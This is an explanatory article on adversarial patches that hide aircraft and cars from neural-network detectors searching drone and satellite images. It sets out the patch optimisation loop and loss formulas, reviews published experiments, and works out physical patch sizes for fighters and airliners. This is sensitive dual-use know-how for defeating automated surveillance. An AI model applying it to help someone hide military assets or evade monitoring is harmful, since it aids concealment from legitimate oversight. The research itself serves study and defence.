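# Adversarial patches that hide aircraft, vehicles and other large objects from automated aerial detection

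## How drone images are searched automatically, and what it means to hide from the search

An adversarial patch is a pattern computed to make a neural network err when the pattern appears in a photograph. Researchers have built such patches to make object detectors miss people, cars and aircraft. An object detector is a neural network that draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class, such as "plane" or "small vehicle", and a confidence score. Attempts to hide large objects from detectors that search aerial images date from about 2020. The researchers' central claim is that a patch can keep a detector from finding a whole aircraft or vehicle while covering only a small part of it. Most of the evidence comes from patches pasted digitally into images, though a few small field tests used printed ones.

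### From the drone to the operator

A drone on a surveillance flight collects more images than people can easily inspect. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO and partners including the Dutch defence ministry, described how the researchers expected such images would usually be searched. A detector would search the footage, and a human operator would confirm or reject each of its findings and use them as cues for closer analysis. The researchers thought this could cut the work of manual inspection by several orders of magnitude. This was a forecast from 2020 and does not show how any particular armed force handles its images today.

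The detector starts with far more boxes than there are objects. YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, processes the image in a single pass. Its second version, YOLOv2, reduces the image to a grid 32 times coarser than the original and predicts five boxes for every cell, so an input of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels yields 5,120 candidates. Each candidate has a position, a width and height, a score for every class, and an objectness score, which is the network's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the box contains any object. Faster R-CNN, also common in this literature, uses two networks. The first slides a small window across the image's features and rates nine boxes of different sizes and shapes at each position, and the second classifies the boxes that rate highly. Faster R-CNN generates about 20,000 regions per image, according to *DPatch* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018).

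Nearly all of these candidates are background, so the software deletes every box whose score falls below a confidence threshold. Several of the remaining boxes usually sit on the same object, a few pixels apart. A further step keeps the highest-scoring box and removes those that overlap it too much. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by their combined area, counting the shared part once (*ABOShips*, 2021). *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) sets the objectness threshold of its car detector at 0.5 and the overlap limit at 0.4.

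Suppose a patch lowers an aircraft's score from 0.9 to 0.3, below the threshold. The network still proposes a box around the aircraft, but the software deletes the box, and as Adhikari and colleagues point out, an asset that the automatic analysis misses does not reach the operator. Anyone who opened the stored image would still see the aircraft, probably with an odd coloured square on the fuselage. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) noted more generally in *Adversarial Patch* that many machine-learning models run without a person checking every input, so an attacker may not mind if the pattern is conspicuous. The patch therefore hides the aircraft only while people rely on the detector to choose what they look at.

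Conventional camouflage also aims to defeat the human eye. Adhikari and colleagues argue that nets suit large assets badly because planes, vessels and buildings are hard to cover, especially in a hurry, and a covered object may keep a recognisable outline. They give no figures for how long a net takes to put up or how often detectors find aircraft under one, so their comparison with nets is only a plausible argument. A patch is still appealing because a crew could lay out a sheet a fraction of the size of the aircraft and leave the rest bare, but they would give up whatever protection a net offers against a person looking at the picture.

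### How researchers score a detector

A patch works if it makes a detector perform worse, which can be measured in several ways. A detection is correct if the intersection over union (IoU) between its box and the true outline of an object exceeds a chosen threshold, often 0.5. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds.

An invented photograph has ten aircraft on an airfield. The table shows what remains of the same set of candidate boxes after the software applies each of three thresholds.

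| Confidence threshold | Boxes left | Correct | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 75% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 87.5% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% | 40% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more aircraft. If patches lowered every aircraft's score by 0.2 and changed nothing else, a detector with a threshold of 0.6 would find four aircraft instead of seven. An operator who suspected this could lower the threshold to 0.4 and recover the missing three, probably with some extra false alarms. Whether a patch "hides" an aircraft therefore depends on the threshold, which the operator sets.

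Average precision (AP) condenses all the thresholds into one number. As Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, explain, one varies the threshold step by step, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve. Real curves zigzag, so a common version smooths them first. In the notation of *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023), slightly simplified:

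AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

where p(r) is the highest precision that the detector reaches at a recall of r or more. For the ten aircraft, with only the three thresholds in the table, this gives 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 0.75, or about 0.81. The last tenth of the recall axis adds nothing, because the detector never finds the tenth aircraft. The mean of the AP over all classes is the mAP.

In practice, AP often depends on the confidence threshold. If the software discards every detection scoring below 0.6 before drawing the curve, the AP in the example falls to 0.66 even without an attack. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, measured this effect on an unattacked YOLOv3 detector, whose mAP was 55.4% with a threshold of 0.001, 50.3% with 0.1 and 40.9% with 0.5. An AP reported after an attack therefore means little without the AP before the attack at the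 same threshold.

A detector's score also depends on what counts as a real object. Mundhenk, Konjevod and colleagues (2016), in *A Large Contextual Dataset for Classification, Detection and Counting of Cars*, compared their detector with human labels in ten aerial scenes. It found 250 of 260 cars, a recall of 96.15%, at a precision of 92.59%. The matching rule was lenient, requiring only that half of the car lie inside a box of fixed size. Du and colleagues trained YOLOv3 on cars from the same collection and reached an mAP of only 0.50 under a stricter overlap rule. Several patch studies use no human labels and treat whatever the detector finds in the clean images as the truth, so the clean score is 100% by construction. That is a fair way to isolate the effect of a patch, but it leaves out every object that the detector would have missed anyway.

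Anything laid over an object hides part of it, so careful researchers repeat the test with a control patch of random colours, in the same size and position. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) did this in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, using photographs of pedestrians and a threshold of 0.4. Recall without a patch was 100% by construction. It fell to 87.14% with the control patch and to 26.46% with their best optimised patch. Covering part of the person therefore accounts for about 13 percentage points of the fall, and the optimised pattern accounts for the remaining 61.

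### The images behind the scores

Objects photographed from above appear at any angle, vary widely in size and often crowd together, so detectors for aerial work need to be trained on aerial images. Studies in this field repeatedly use three public collections of such images.

- DOTA, which Xia, Bai and colleagues (2017), in *DOTA*, assembled from Google Earth and other sources, has 2,806 images and 188,282 labelled objects in 15 categories, planes and ships among them; *Object Detection in Aerial Images* (2021) enlarged it to 11,268 images and about 1.8 million objects.
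- COWC (Cars Overhead With Context), the collection of Mundhenk and colleagues, has 32,716 cars from six places in North America, Germany and New Zealand, and leaves out large trucks.
- VisDrone, which Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Detection and Tracking Meet Drones Challenge*, describe, has 10,209 still images and 263 video clips that drones took over 14 Chinese cities.

The ground sampling distance, the length on the ground that one pixel covers, limits what a patch can do in such images. Images in the COWC dataset have a standard resolution of 15 centimetres per pixel, so a car is 24 to 48 pixels long. A printed sheet one metre across would be about seven pixels wide, and any detail in its pattern smaller than a pixel would be lost.

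### What the attacker knows

Security researchers set out their assumptions in a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Du and colleagues assume an attacker who wants to keep the cars in one chosen place from being found from the air by one particular detector. The attacker can compute patterns, print them and lay them on or around the cars, and knows everything about the detector, down to the values of its parameters. An attack made with this knowledge is called a white-box attack, and one made without it is a black-box attack. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute, uses the same division for attacks on finished models and covers transferability under a separate heading. For patches, transfer means the effect a patch has on a detector other than the one its makers optimised it against.

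The white-box assumption favors the attacker. Du and colleagues defend it by arguing that the operator may use an open-source detector, that an attacker may be able to reverse-engineer the detector, and that defenders should know the worst case anyway. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, make the same assumption and call the result an upper bound on the vulnerability. Someone hiding an aircraft from a stranger's drone would seldom know this much, and Adhikari and colleagues concede that nobody on the ground knows in advance which detector will process the footage. White-box figures are therefore best read as an upper limit, and how far a real attempt would fall below it depends on how well the patch transfers to the detector in use.

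A second distinction is between digital and physical attacks. A digital attack changes pixel values in the image file, so the attacker needs access to that file. A physical attack places an object in the scene, where printing, weather and distance all affect the colours the camera records. Much of the aerial research falls between the two. Researchers paste a patch into existing photographs, randomly varying its size, angle and brightness, to simulate a printed one.

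### From invisible changes to visible patches

The research on patches grew out of a discovery about image classifiers, networks that give a whole picture a single label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a picture that would produce a wrong label of their choice. Changes too faint for a person to notice made a network label a range of photographs "ostrich". They called such pictures adversarial examples. Random noise was much less effective. A classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, while far weaker computed distortions brought its accuracy to zero. Some of the altered digits also transferred, meaning that they fooled networks that had not been used to compute them, but the rate varied from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks.

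An attack that adjusts every pixel is of little use to someone who cannot edit the image file. Brown and colleagues instead covered a small part of the scene with a conspicuous sticker whose pattern was computed. In their demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but labelled it "toaster" with 99% confidence when the sticker was on the table. The same sticker could be used in any scene. A picture of a real toaster, used as a control, was much less effective. They expected the method to work less well against object detectors, which they thought would detect the sticker as a toaster and still detect the other objects.

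Liu and colleagues confirmed that this sticker did not disturb Faster R-CNN, which still recognised everything around it. A classifier returns one answer per picture, whereas a detector rates thousands of regions. The team's own patch, DPatch, attacked the positions and labels of the detector's boxes simultaneously. A 40-by-40-pixel square in the corner of the image lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 75.1% to under 3% (the exact value differs between the paper's abstract, text and tables).

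Lee and Kolter then found a serious fault in DPatch: the method did not limit pixel values to the range an image can hold, so no printer could have reproduced the pattern. With valid colours and random positions, DPatch only lowered the mAP of YOLOv3 from 55.4% to 39.6%. Lee and Kolter's different objective lowered it to 13.8% under the same conditions. They also printed their patch on ordinary paper and held it up to a webcam, where it suppressed the detection of objects it did not touch. Its effect weakened with distance, and the most confident detections survived, so a patch placed some way from an aircraft may not hide it.

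Two months earlier, Thys and colleagues had taken a more direct approach by putting the patch on the thing to be hidden. Previous printed attacks on detectors had mostly dealt with stop signs, which all look alike, whereas this patch had to work for people who differ in build, clothing and posture. It was a square about 40 centimetres wide that a person held in front of the body. In video footage it generally hid the person from YOLOv2 if held in the right place, but Thys and colleagues gave no detection rates for the printed version. Aircraft also vary in appearance, and Adhikari and colleagues based their 2020 training method for aerial images on the one Thys and colleagues had used.

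## How a patch is computed, and why a small pattern can suppress a whole object

Researchers compute a patch with the same method that trains a detector. In training, the software runs photographs through the network, expresses the error as a single number called the loss, and slightly adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss. The weights are the millions of numbers that determine what the network computes. To make a patch, researchers keep the weights fixed and adjust the patch's pixels. A procedure called backpropagation calculates the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change as each pixel became brighter or darker. The calculation runs backwards through the whole network and needs all its weights, so the basic method is a white-box attack.

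### The optimisation loop

Thys and colleagues set out the procedure for hiding people, and Adhikari and colleagues and Du and colleagues adapted it to aircraft and cars with few changes. It runs as follows:

1. The software fills the patch with random colours.
2. It takes a batch of training images and makes a copy of the patch for every annotated object in them, randomly changing each copy's size, angle, brightness and contrast and adding some noise.
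3. It pastes each copy onto its object, at a set position relative to the object's box.
4. It runs the detector on the patched images and computes the loss.
5. It calculates the gradient and changes the patch's pixels a little in the direction that lowers the loss.
6. It returns to the second step with the next batch.

All the copies come from one pattern, so the final patch is a compromise between thousands of objects. Adhikari and colleagues trained a single pattern for different types of aircraft on 2,200 images containing aircraft, going through the set 200 times. This took about 30 hours per patch on one consumer graphics card.

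The loop requires the position of each object. Adhikari and colleagues took the positions from the human labels in DOTA, whereas Thys and colleagues used the boxes that the target detector produced on their photographs of pedestrians. The second method also works on unlabelled photographs, so an attacker can use footage of the place where the patch will lie. Du and colleagues did this with 780 photographs of one street and 500 of one car park, and removed the detector's false alarms by hand. They therefore fitted each patch to one scene as well as one detector, and they tested it on other photographs of the same scene, so their results are probably better than the same patches would achieve elsewhere.

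### What the loss contains

In the notation of Du and colleagues, the loss for one image is

L(P) = max(S) + δ · NPS(P) + γ · TV(P)

where P is the patch and S is the set of objectness scores that the detector gives to all its candidate boxes in the patched image. NPS and TV are penalties that depend only on the patch, and δ and γ are weights that the researchers choose. Du and colleagues set δ to 0.01 and γ to 2.5. The formula has lasted well: *ARMOR* (2026), a proposal for defending aerial detectors, still describes the attack on YOLOv3 as minimising the detector's confidence together with these two penalties.

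NPS, the non-printability score, measures how far the patch's colours lie from those a printer can produce:

NPS(P) = Σ min ‖p − c‖

The sum runs over every pixel p of the patch, and the minimum over every colour c in a list of printable colours. Each pixel thus contributes its distance to the nearest printable colour. TV, the total variation, measures how abruptly the colours change:

TV(P) = Σ √[(p(i,j) − p(i+1,j))² + (p(i,j) − p(i,j+1))²]

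Here p(i,j) is the brightness of the pixel in row i and column j, and the formula compares it with the pixels below it and to its right. For a colour patch, Du and colleagues add up the results for red, green and blue.

A grey patch of two by two pixels shows how to calculate the non-printability score (NPS) and the total variation (TV). Suppose 0 is black, 1 is white, and the printer can produce only the greys 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The top row of the patch is 0.9 and 0.5, and the bottom row is 0.6 and 0.1. Only the 0.6 is unprintable, and it is 0.1 from the nearest printable grey, so the NPS is 0.1. The TV compares each pixel with the ones to its right and below. The top-left pixel differs from these by 0.4 and 0.3, so it adds √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5. The top-right pixel has only the one below and adds 0.4, and the bottom-left has only the one to its right and adds 0.5. The bottom-right has neither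 and adds nothing, so the TV is 1.4.

With the weights Du and colleagues used, printability adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to this patch's loss and smoothness adds 2.5 × 1.4 = 3.5. Smoothness evidently matters far more at these settings. A uniform patch of grey 0.5 would score zero on both penalties, so only the objectness term gives the patch a pattern.

The example also shows that the published formulas are incomplete. Both sums grow with the number of pixels, which was 32,000 in the roof patch of Du and colleagues, while the objectness term can never exceed 1. At a weight of 2.5, the smoothness penalty would far outweigh the other terms, so the software presumably divides the sums by the number of pixels.

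Researchers can add further terms in the same way. For example, Adhikari and colleagues added a term that penalised colourfulness in one of their patches to make it less conspicuous.

### One maximum for many objects

The first term of the loss depends only on the highest objectness score in the image. If an image shows ten aircraft on an airfield, the detector therefore contributes to the gradient through only one box at each step, usually the one around the aircraft that the patch hides worst. Once that box's score drops below another's, the next step lowers the score of the other box instead. This term is low only when every score in the image is low, but making a well-hidden aircraft even harder to detect does not reduce it.

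*CDUPatch* (2025), an attack on detectors that use both visible and infrared images, instead minimises the mean score of all the detected boxes. The maximum and the mean can rank patches in opposite order. Suppose that one patch leaves all ten aircraft with a score of 0.35, while another leaves nine with 0.05 and the tenth with 0.9. The first patch has the lower maximum (0.35 against 0.9), but the second has the lower mean (0.135 against 0.35). At a confidence threshold of 0.4, the first patch hides all ten aircraft and the second hides nine. If one detection is enough to make an operator look at the whole airfield, the maximum is the better loss for the attacker.

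Minimising the highest objectness score in an image works less well when the image shows other things besides the target. Objectness is not tied to any one class, and DOTA images can include vehicles and ships as well as aircraft, so an unpatched lorry beside the runway may have the highest score. The gradient then shifts the patches on the aircraft towards hiding the lorry, so such images would contribute little to hiding the aircraft.

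### Objectness, class or both

YOLO multiplies a box's objectness by its class probability to get the final score, so an attacker can try to lower either factor or their product. Thys and colleagues compared all three approaches in their test on pedestrians. The patch designed to lower objectness worked best, cutting recall to 26.46%. Recall was 39.31% with the patch designed to lower the product and 77.58% with the one designed to lower only the "person" class probability. A control patch gave 87.14%, so the class attack did little more than cover part of the person.

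The class attack tended to make the detector report the patch as another kind of object, and one of the patches that attacked the product came to look like a teddy bear. Mislabelling would be a poor result for someone hiding an aircraft, because a box labelled "ship" on an airfield still draws attention to the spot. Thys and colleagues also note that such a patch transfers less well to detectors whose training data lack the substitute class.

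*Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019) found a much smaller difference between attacking objectness and attacking class probability. In that experiment, the patch sat in the corner of each photograph, away from the objects, and a new one was computed for every photograph. The mAP of YOLOv2 fell from 76.04% to 55.42% when the patch attacked class probability and to 58.49% when it attacked objectness. The software kept every box with an objectness above 0.005, so the objectness attack had to push a box's score below that value to remove it. The attack would probably have done better at the threshold of 0.4 that Thys and colleagues used. The evidence for the objectness loss comes mainly from one test with people, but the loss suits the purpose of hiding something, and the aerial studies adopted it. Combined losses are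 still used outside aerial detection. For example, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) multiplies the mean objectness by a class loss.

### Random transformations

A patch computed for one exact position, size and lighting may fail as soon as any of them changes. The random alterations in the second step of the loop are meant to prevent this. Researchers call the method expectation over transformation. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) gives the formula for the sticker of Brown and colleagues, which maximises the average probability of a chosen wrong label. A patch that hides objects minimises an average loss instead:

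P* = argmin E[L(A(P, x, t))]

A(P, x, t) is the image x with a copy of the patch P pasted in after the random transformation t, and E is the average over all images and transformations. Nobody can compute this average exactly, so the software draws new transformations for each batch, and the randomness evens out over thousands of small steps. Every operation between the patch and the loss must also let the gradient pass back through it.

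Researchers choose the ranges to match the conditions they expect in the field. Du and colleagues rotated their patches by up to 20 degrees either way, varied the contrast between 0.8 and 1.2 times the original, and shifted the brightness by up to a tenth of the full scale. The rotations simulated careless placement, and the contrast and brightness changes simulated lighting and imperfect printing.

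A patch withstands a disturbance better when the optimisation loop includes it, as Saha and colleagues showed with blur. Blurring the patched images raised the detector's mAP from 56.24% to 71.53%, undoing most of the damage. When they added the same blur to the optimisation, the new patch lowered the mAP to 53.25% despite the blur. The method offers no such protection against variation that the loop leaves out. Thys and colleagues always pasted their patch at the centre of the person during training, and in most cases where it failed to hide someone, it was off-centre.

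Adhikari and colleagues rotated their patches through the full 360 degrees because aerial images have no fixed orientation. The finished patches consisted mostly of circular patterns. Over many random rotations, each pixel at a given distance from the centre occupies every position on that ring about equally often, so all the pixels on the ring receive similar adjustments and drift towards the same colour. Pixels on different rings never change places, so they can keep different colours. The result resembles a target, with concentric rings that look the same in every orientation.

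The argument explains a tendency toward rings but does not prove that rings are the best solution. A lopsided pattern and its rotated copies all have the same average loss, which could in principle be lower than that of any ring pattern. A symmetric patch also can't use a pattern that would work especially well at one angle. Du and colleagues avoided this limitation by allowing only 20 degrees of rotation, but their patch might do worse if the drone photographed the street from another side.

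### How smooth a patch should be

Woo and Lee found that a moderate smoothness penalty greatly strengthened the attack, though it might be expected to weaken it because it seems intended to make the patch easier to print. They computed patches with seven values of γ and measured the average objectness reduction rate (AORR), a metric from Du and colleagues. AORR is the average percentage by which a digitally inserted patch lowers an object's objectness score, so a car whose score drops from 0.9 to 0.3 counts as 67%.

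| Smoothness weight γ | AORR |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.18% |
| 1.0 | 80.79% |
| 2.5 | 79.37% |
| 4.0 | 76.23% |
| 5.5 | 72.54% |
| 20.0 | 53.52% |
| 40.0 | 47.19% |

This test used patches designed as strips for the ground around a car, a YOLOv3 detector, and training that included simulated weather. The values for 1.0 and 2.5 are too close to rank. When Woo and Lee also added simulated weather to the test images, 2.5 was slightly ahead, with 71.80% against 71.32%. They preferred 2.5, partly because the patch looked less unnatural.

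Woo and Lee attribute the poor result at zero to the patch lacking the regular structure it needs for stable physical use. This cannot be the whole reason, because in this test they pasted the patches into the images digitally rather than printing them. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) offer a better explanation in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*. Neighbouring colours mix and fine patterns vanish whenever software shrinks a patch or a camera photographs it from further away.

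This effect is extreme from the air. Woo and Lee's strips were 400 by 25 pixels as digital images and 3.2 metres by 20 centimetres in print. At 15 centimetres per pixel, the resolution of the COWC images used to train the detector, such a strip is about 21 pixels long and little more than one pixel wide, so each pixel of the photograph covers about 350 pixels of the original patch. The smoothness penalty favours broad areas of colour that remain visible after the shrinking. For the same purpose, Bagley and colleagues divide the patch into areas of uniform colour whose boundaries shift during the optimisation. They report stronger attacks in both digital and physical tests. The physical tests displayed the patches on a screen and used life-sized cardboard cut-outs in place of people.

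Woo and Lee argue that too much smoothing removes the fine patterns that suppress the detector's score. Their results partly support this, since the reduction in objectness fell from 80.79% to 47.19% at a smoothing weight of 40. But the strip made at that weight was almost uniform in colour, and it still worked better than strips with a random pattern, which lowered objectness by only 20.65%. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from plain colour. Woo and Lee used only random patterns as a control, so it remains unclear how well a strip in an arbitrary single colour would have done.

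Other evidence also suggests that a patch's effect does not depend mainly on fine detail. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) examined the earlier suggestion that the harmful part of a patch lies mainly in its high-frequency components, meaning rapid changes from pixel to pixel. It found that these components differed little between patches designed to look natural and other patches, although some of the natural-looking ones were much harder to defend against.

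### Why a small region can sway a whole box

A patch one-tenth as wide and one-tenth as high as an aircraft's box covers 1% of the box and leaves the rest of the aircraft in plain view. The detector can still miss the aircraft, partly because of the size of the receptive field, the area of the image that can influence a given number inside the network. Each layer of a convolutional network combines neighbouring values from the layer before, so this area grows from layer to layer. In the final layers it can be larger than the object and even span the whole image.

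*DetectorGuard* (2021) gives a formula for how far the influence of a patch can spread. Along each side of the network's output grid, a patch can affect at most

⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

cells, where p is the width of the patch, r the width of the receptive field and s the distance between the centres of neighbouring fields, all in pixels, and the brackets mean rounding up. Take a patch 40 pixels wide and a spacing of 32 pixels, as in YOLOv2. If the receptive field were 33 pixels wide, the patch could affect three cells in each direction, or nine in all. With a field of 483 pixels it could affect 17 in each direction, or 289 in all. These are upper limits, since a cell depends much more on the centre of its field than on the edges. A patch in the middle of an aircraft is well placed in this respect, because it lies near the centre of the field of the very cells that propose a box around the aircraft.

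*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) measured this spread in ResNet-50, an image classifier whose receptive field is 483 pixels wide. The network classifies an image by averaging features computed at many positions. Xiang and colleagues extracted a separate prediction for each position and counted how many were wrong. On photographs from ten classes, a patch covering 3% of the image raised the share of wrong local predictions from 15.3% to 56.4%, and the network misclassified 99.1% of the images.

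The spread alone cannot explain that last figure, because almost 44% of the local predictions were still correct. Xiang and colleagues found that the patch also produced extremely large values for the wrong class, which dominated the average. For example, if nine positions each give 2 points to "dog" and a tenth gives 40 points to "toaster", the averages are 1.8 for "dog" and 4 for "toaster", so the model picks "toaster".

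It is less certain how far this applies to detectors. YOLO scores the boxes of each cell separately instead of averaging over the whole image. But its earlier layers add up values from neighbouring positions, so a few very large values near the patch could still outweigh the response to the wings and tail. This is a plausible extension of the findings on classifiers, but Xiang and colleagues did not test it on detectors.

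Detectors also use context, the surroundings in which an object usually appears, and Saha and colleagues tested this directly. They computed one patch for each object class and placed it in the top-left corner of photographs, using only those in which it did not touch any object of that class. The patch covered less than 6% of the image. YOLOv2's mAP dropped from 76.85% to 56.24%. The largest drop was for aeroplanes, photographed mostly from the ground, whose AP fell from 79.25% to 29.66%. In a parallel test with a separate patch for each photograph, white squares and random noise in the same corner had no effect, so the patch's pattern caused the drop.

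Saha and colleagues then replaced the filters in the last layers of the network with filters one pixel wide, which shrank the receptive field. The attack stopped working, and mAP was 59.55% before it and 59.57% after it. The change also lowered the detector's accuracy on clean images by 17 points. They also tried keeping the architecture and training the network to rely less on anything outside an object's box. This network scored 76.09% on clean images and 64.84% under attack, a drop about half as large as the attack caused before this training. Altering the suspected cause reduced or eliminated the effect, which is good evidence that large receptive fields and context make distant patches possible.

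A large receptive field explains less about a patch on the fuselage, because the patch lies inside the object's own box and even a small receptive field centred there would include it. Such a patch may instead work by weakening the features the network uses to recognise that kind of object. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed patterned clothing to hide pedestrians from high-mounted cameras. In *AdvSerial*, they distinguish attacks that suppress an object's features from attacks that attract the network's response to the patch itself. They argue that suppressing the features of a person gives steadier results, because attracting the response tends to create false detections without removing the true one.

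Researchers disagree about which features matter. One influential study, which Huang and colleagues cite, found that image networks rely mainly on texture, while a recent one found that they depend mostly on local shape, such as short stretches of outline. If the second view is right, a patch could hide an aircraft by disrupting the network's response to a few decisive edges. Huang and colleagues support their account with visualisations of the network's internal responses. These are compatible with the account but do not show that the weakened features caused the missed detections.

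*AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, a 2026 analysis of face recognition, maps the activity in the network's last feature layer and shows nearly all of it concentrated on the patch. This matches the dominant values that Xiang and colleagues measured, but the same limit applies because the network compares faces and does not search for objects.

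An experiment that intervenes in the network can show more than a map. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) did this with a model that controls a robot from camera images. It identified internal features associated with an attack and suppressed them whenever a separate detector reported a patch. In the harder of two settings, a patch showing a robot gripper had cut the robot's success rate to 4.4%, and the intervention raised it to 33.6%, so the patch did part of its harm through those features. Suppressing them all the time reduced success to zero, so the robot evidently needed the same features to work normally. The gripper was an ordinary, unoptimised picture, yet it did more damage than an optimised patch in the same tests. Some of a patch's harm may come from showing the network something it has learned to treat as important.

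## Patch size and number: the 2020 experiment on aircraft and what followed

A patch that had to cover a large part of an aircraft would have no advantage over a camouflage net. Adhikari and colleagues therefore tested how the effect changes with the size of the patch, and also with its position, number and colourfulness. They cut the DOTA images into squares of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, used 2,200 squares with aircraft to compute the patches, and tested the patches on another 850. The target was a publicly available YOLOv2 detector whose developers had already trained it on DOTA. The team computed a separate pattern for each of five configurations:

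- a large patch on the aircraft, 0.2 times as wide and as high as the aircraft's bounding box;
- a small patch on the aircraft, 0.1 times as wide and as high as the box;
- a large patch next to the aircraft;
- a small patch on the aircraft in subdued colours;
- two patches on the aircraft, each 0.075 times as wide and as high as the box.

The team pasted every patch into the images digitally. They used the detector's own detections in the clean images, at a confidence threshold of 0.4, as ground truth, so the AP without a patch is 100%. They repeated each test with a control patch of random colours. The last two columns of the table split the total drop in AP into the part the control patch also caused and the part only the optimised pattern caused.

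| Configuration | AP with control patch | AP with optimised patch | Points lost to the control | Further points lost to the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 52.3% | 5.6% | 47.7 | 46.7 |
| Small, on the aircraft | 94.0% | 37.8% | 6.0 | 56.2 |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 99.0% | 83.3% | 1.0 | 15.7 |

The less colourful patch lowered the AP much less than the small full-colour patch did, and the pair of patches worked no better than the single small one.

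With the large patch in place, recall was 0% at a precision of 80%, so an operator could not recover the aircraft by choosing a better threshold. In an example image of jet fighters, all but one of the jets scored between 0.45 and 0.78 with random patches, but with optimised patches they scored between 0.01 and 0.04, apart from one at 0.14. To find them again, the operator would have to lower the threshold from 0.4 to about 0.01 and look through everything else the detector reports at that level.

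Adhikari and colleagues conclude that colour plays an important role, because the less colourful patch had a weak effect. This also raises a doubt about the control, whose random colours average to grey. An optimised patch differs from it in overall colour as well as in pattern, so strong colour alone may account for some of the points in the last column. Scrambling the optimised patch would give a control with the same colours and no pattern. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) included such a control when they tested a different kind of attack in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*.

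### Why the large patch hides more and the small one gains more

AP fell to 5.6% with the large patch and 37.8% with the small one, so the large patch hid aircraft better. Relative to its control, however, the small pattern lowered AP by 56.2 points, compared with 46.7 for the large one. Adhikari and colleagues remark that the small pattern seems more powerful in this respect.

The difference arises mostly because the controls left different amounts of AP to remove. A large square of random colours had already cut the AP to 52.3%, so the large pattern could lower it by at most another 52.3 points. The small control left the AP at 94.0%. As a share of what the control left, the large pattern removed 89% (46.7 of 52.3 points) and the small pattern removed 60% (56.2 of 94.0), so the large pattern is also stronger by this measure.

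The remaining AP is the relevant figure for hiding an aircraft, and it is lower with the large patch. The gain over the control is a better measure of whether a computed pattern is worth the effort. That gain is larger for the small patch, because an arbitrary sheet of that size has almost no effect.

A test outside aerial imagery suggests that the benefit of size levels off. *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) compared optimised patches with white patches of the same size in the same place, so its success rate excludes the effect of merely covering part of the image. Patches smaller than 60 by 60 pixels never exceeded a success rate of 50%. The rate passed 90% at 100 by 100 pixels (5.78% of the image) and rose little with larger patches. The test used only eight images, so the exact sizes deserve little weight.

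### How large the patches would be on a real aircraft

A patch 0.2 times as wide and as high as the box covers 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of it. The small patch covers 1%, and the pair covers 2 × 0.075² = 1.1%. The table gives the patch widths in metres for a fighter in a box 15 metres square and an airliner in a box 35 metres square, and in pixels at 30 centimetres per pixel, a resolution typical of detailed satellite images.

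| Patch | Share of the box | Width on the fighter | Width on the airliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4% | 3.0 m (10 pixels) | 7.0 m (23 pixels) |
| Small | 1% | 1.5 m (5 pixels) | 3.5 m (12 pixels) |
| Each of the pair | 0.56% | 1.1 m (4 pixels) | 2.6 m (9 pixels) |

Two people could carry a sheet 1.5 metres wide. A sheet seven metres wide would not fit on the fuselage of a common short-haul airliner, which is only about four metres across, so the rest would have to lie over the wings. The software that pastes patches into photographs does not account for this and lays a flat square over whatever is there.

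The large control patch removed almost half of the AP, which seems too much for a patch that supposedly covered 4% of the box. For comparison, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EVD4UAV*, put patches on vehicle roofs in drone images, each covering up to 40% of the average vehicle's area. Random noise in the same place lowered the mean AP of their YOLOv8 detector only from 98.8% to 96.3%.

The patches in the 2020 experiment may have been larger than the paper states. A file of code that pastes patches onto objects, *patch_transformer.py*, contains a rule for setting their size. It is not the code of Adhikari and colleagues, but its ranges for rotation, contrast and brightness match those of Du and colleagues, who also adapted the method of Thys and colleagues, so the rule probably goes back to the common source. In slightly simplified form it is

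side of the patch = 0.2 × √(w² + h²)

where w and h are the width and height of the object's box. The square root is the diagonal of the box, which is longer than either side. On a box of 100 by 100 pixels the patch is therefore 28 pixels wide, not 20, and covers 8% of the box. On a box twice as long as it is wide, it covers 10%.

If the 2020 experiment used this rule and the factor of 0.2 was reported as a share of the width and height, all the areas in the table would double. The small patch would cover 2% of a square box and the pair 2.25%. The large patch would be 4.2 metres wide on the fighter and 9.9 metres on the airliner, so a patch printed from the published proportions would be too small. The ratios between the configurations would stay the same, and the conclusion that a patch can hide an aircraft while covering a small part of it would still hold.

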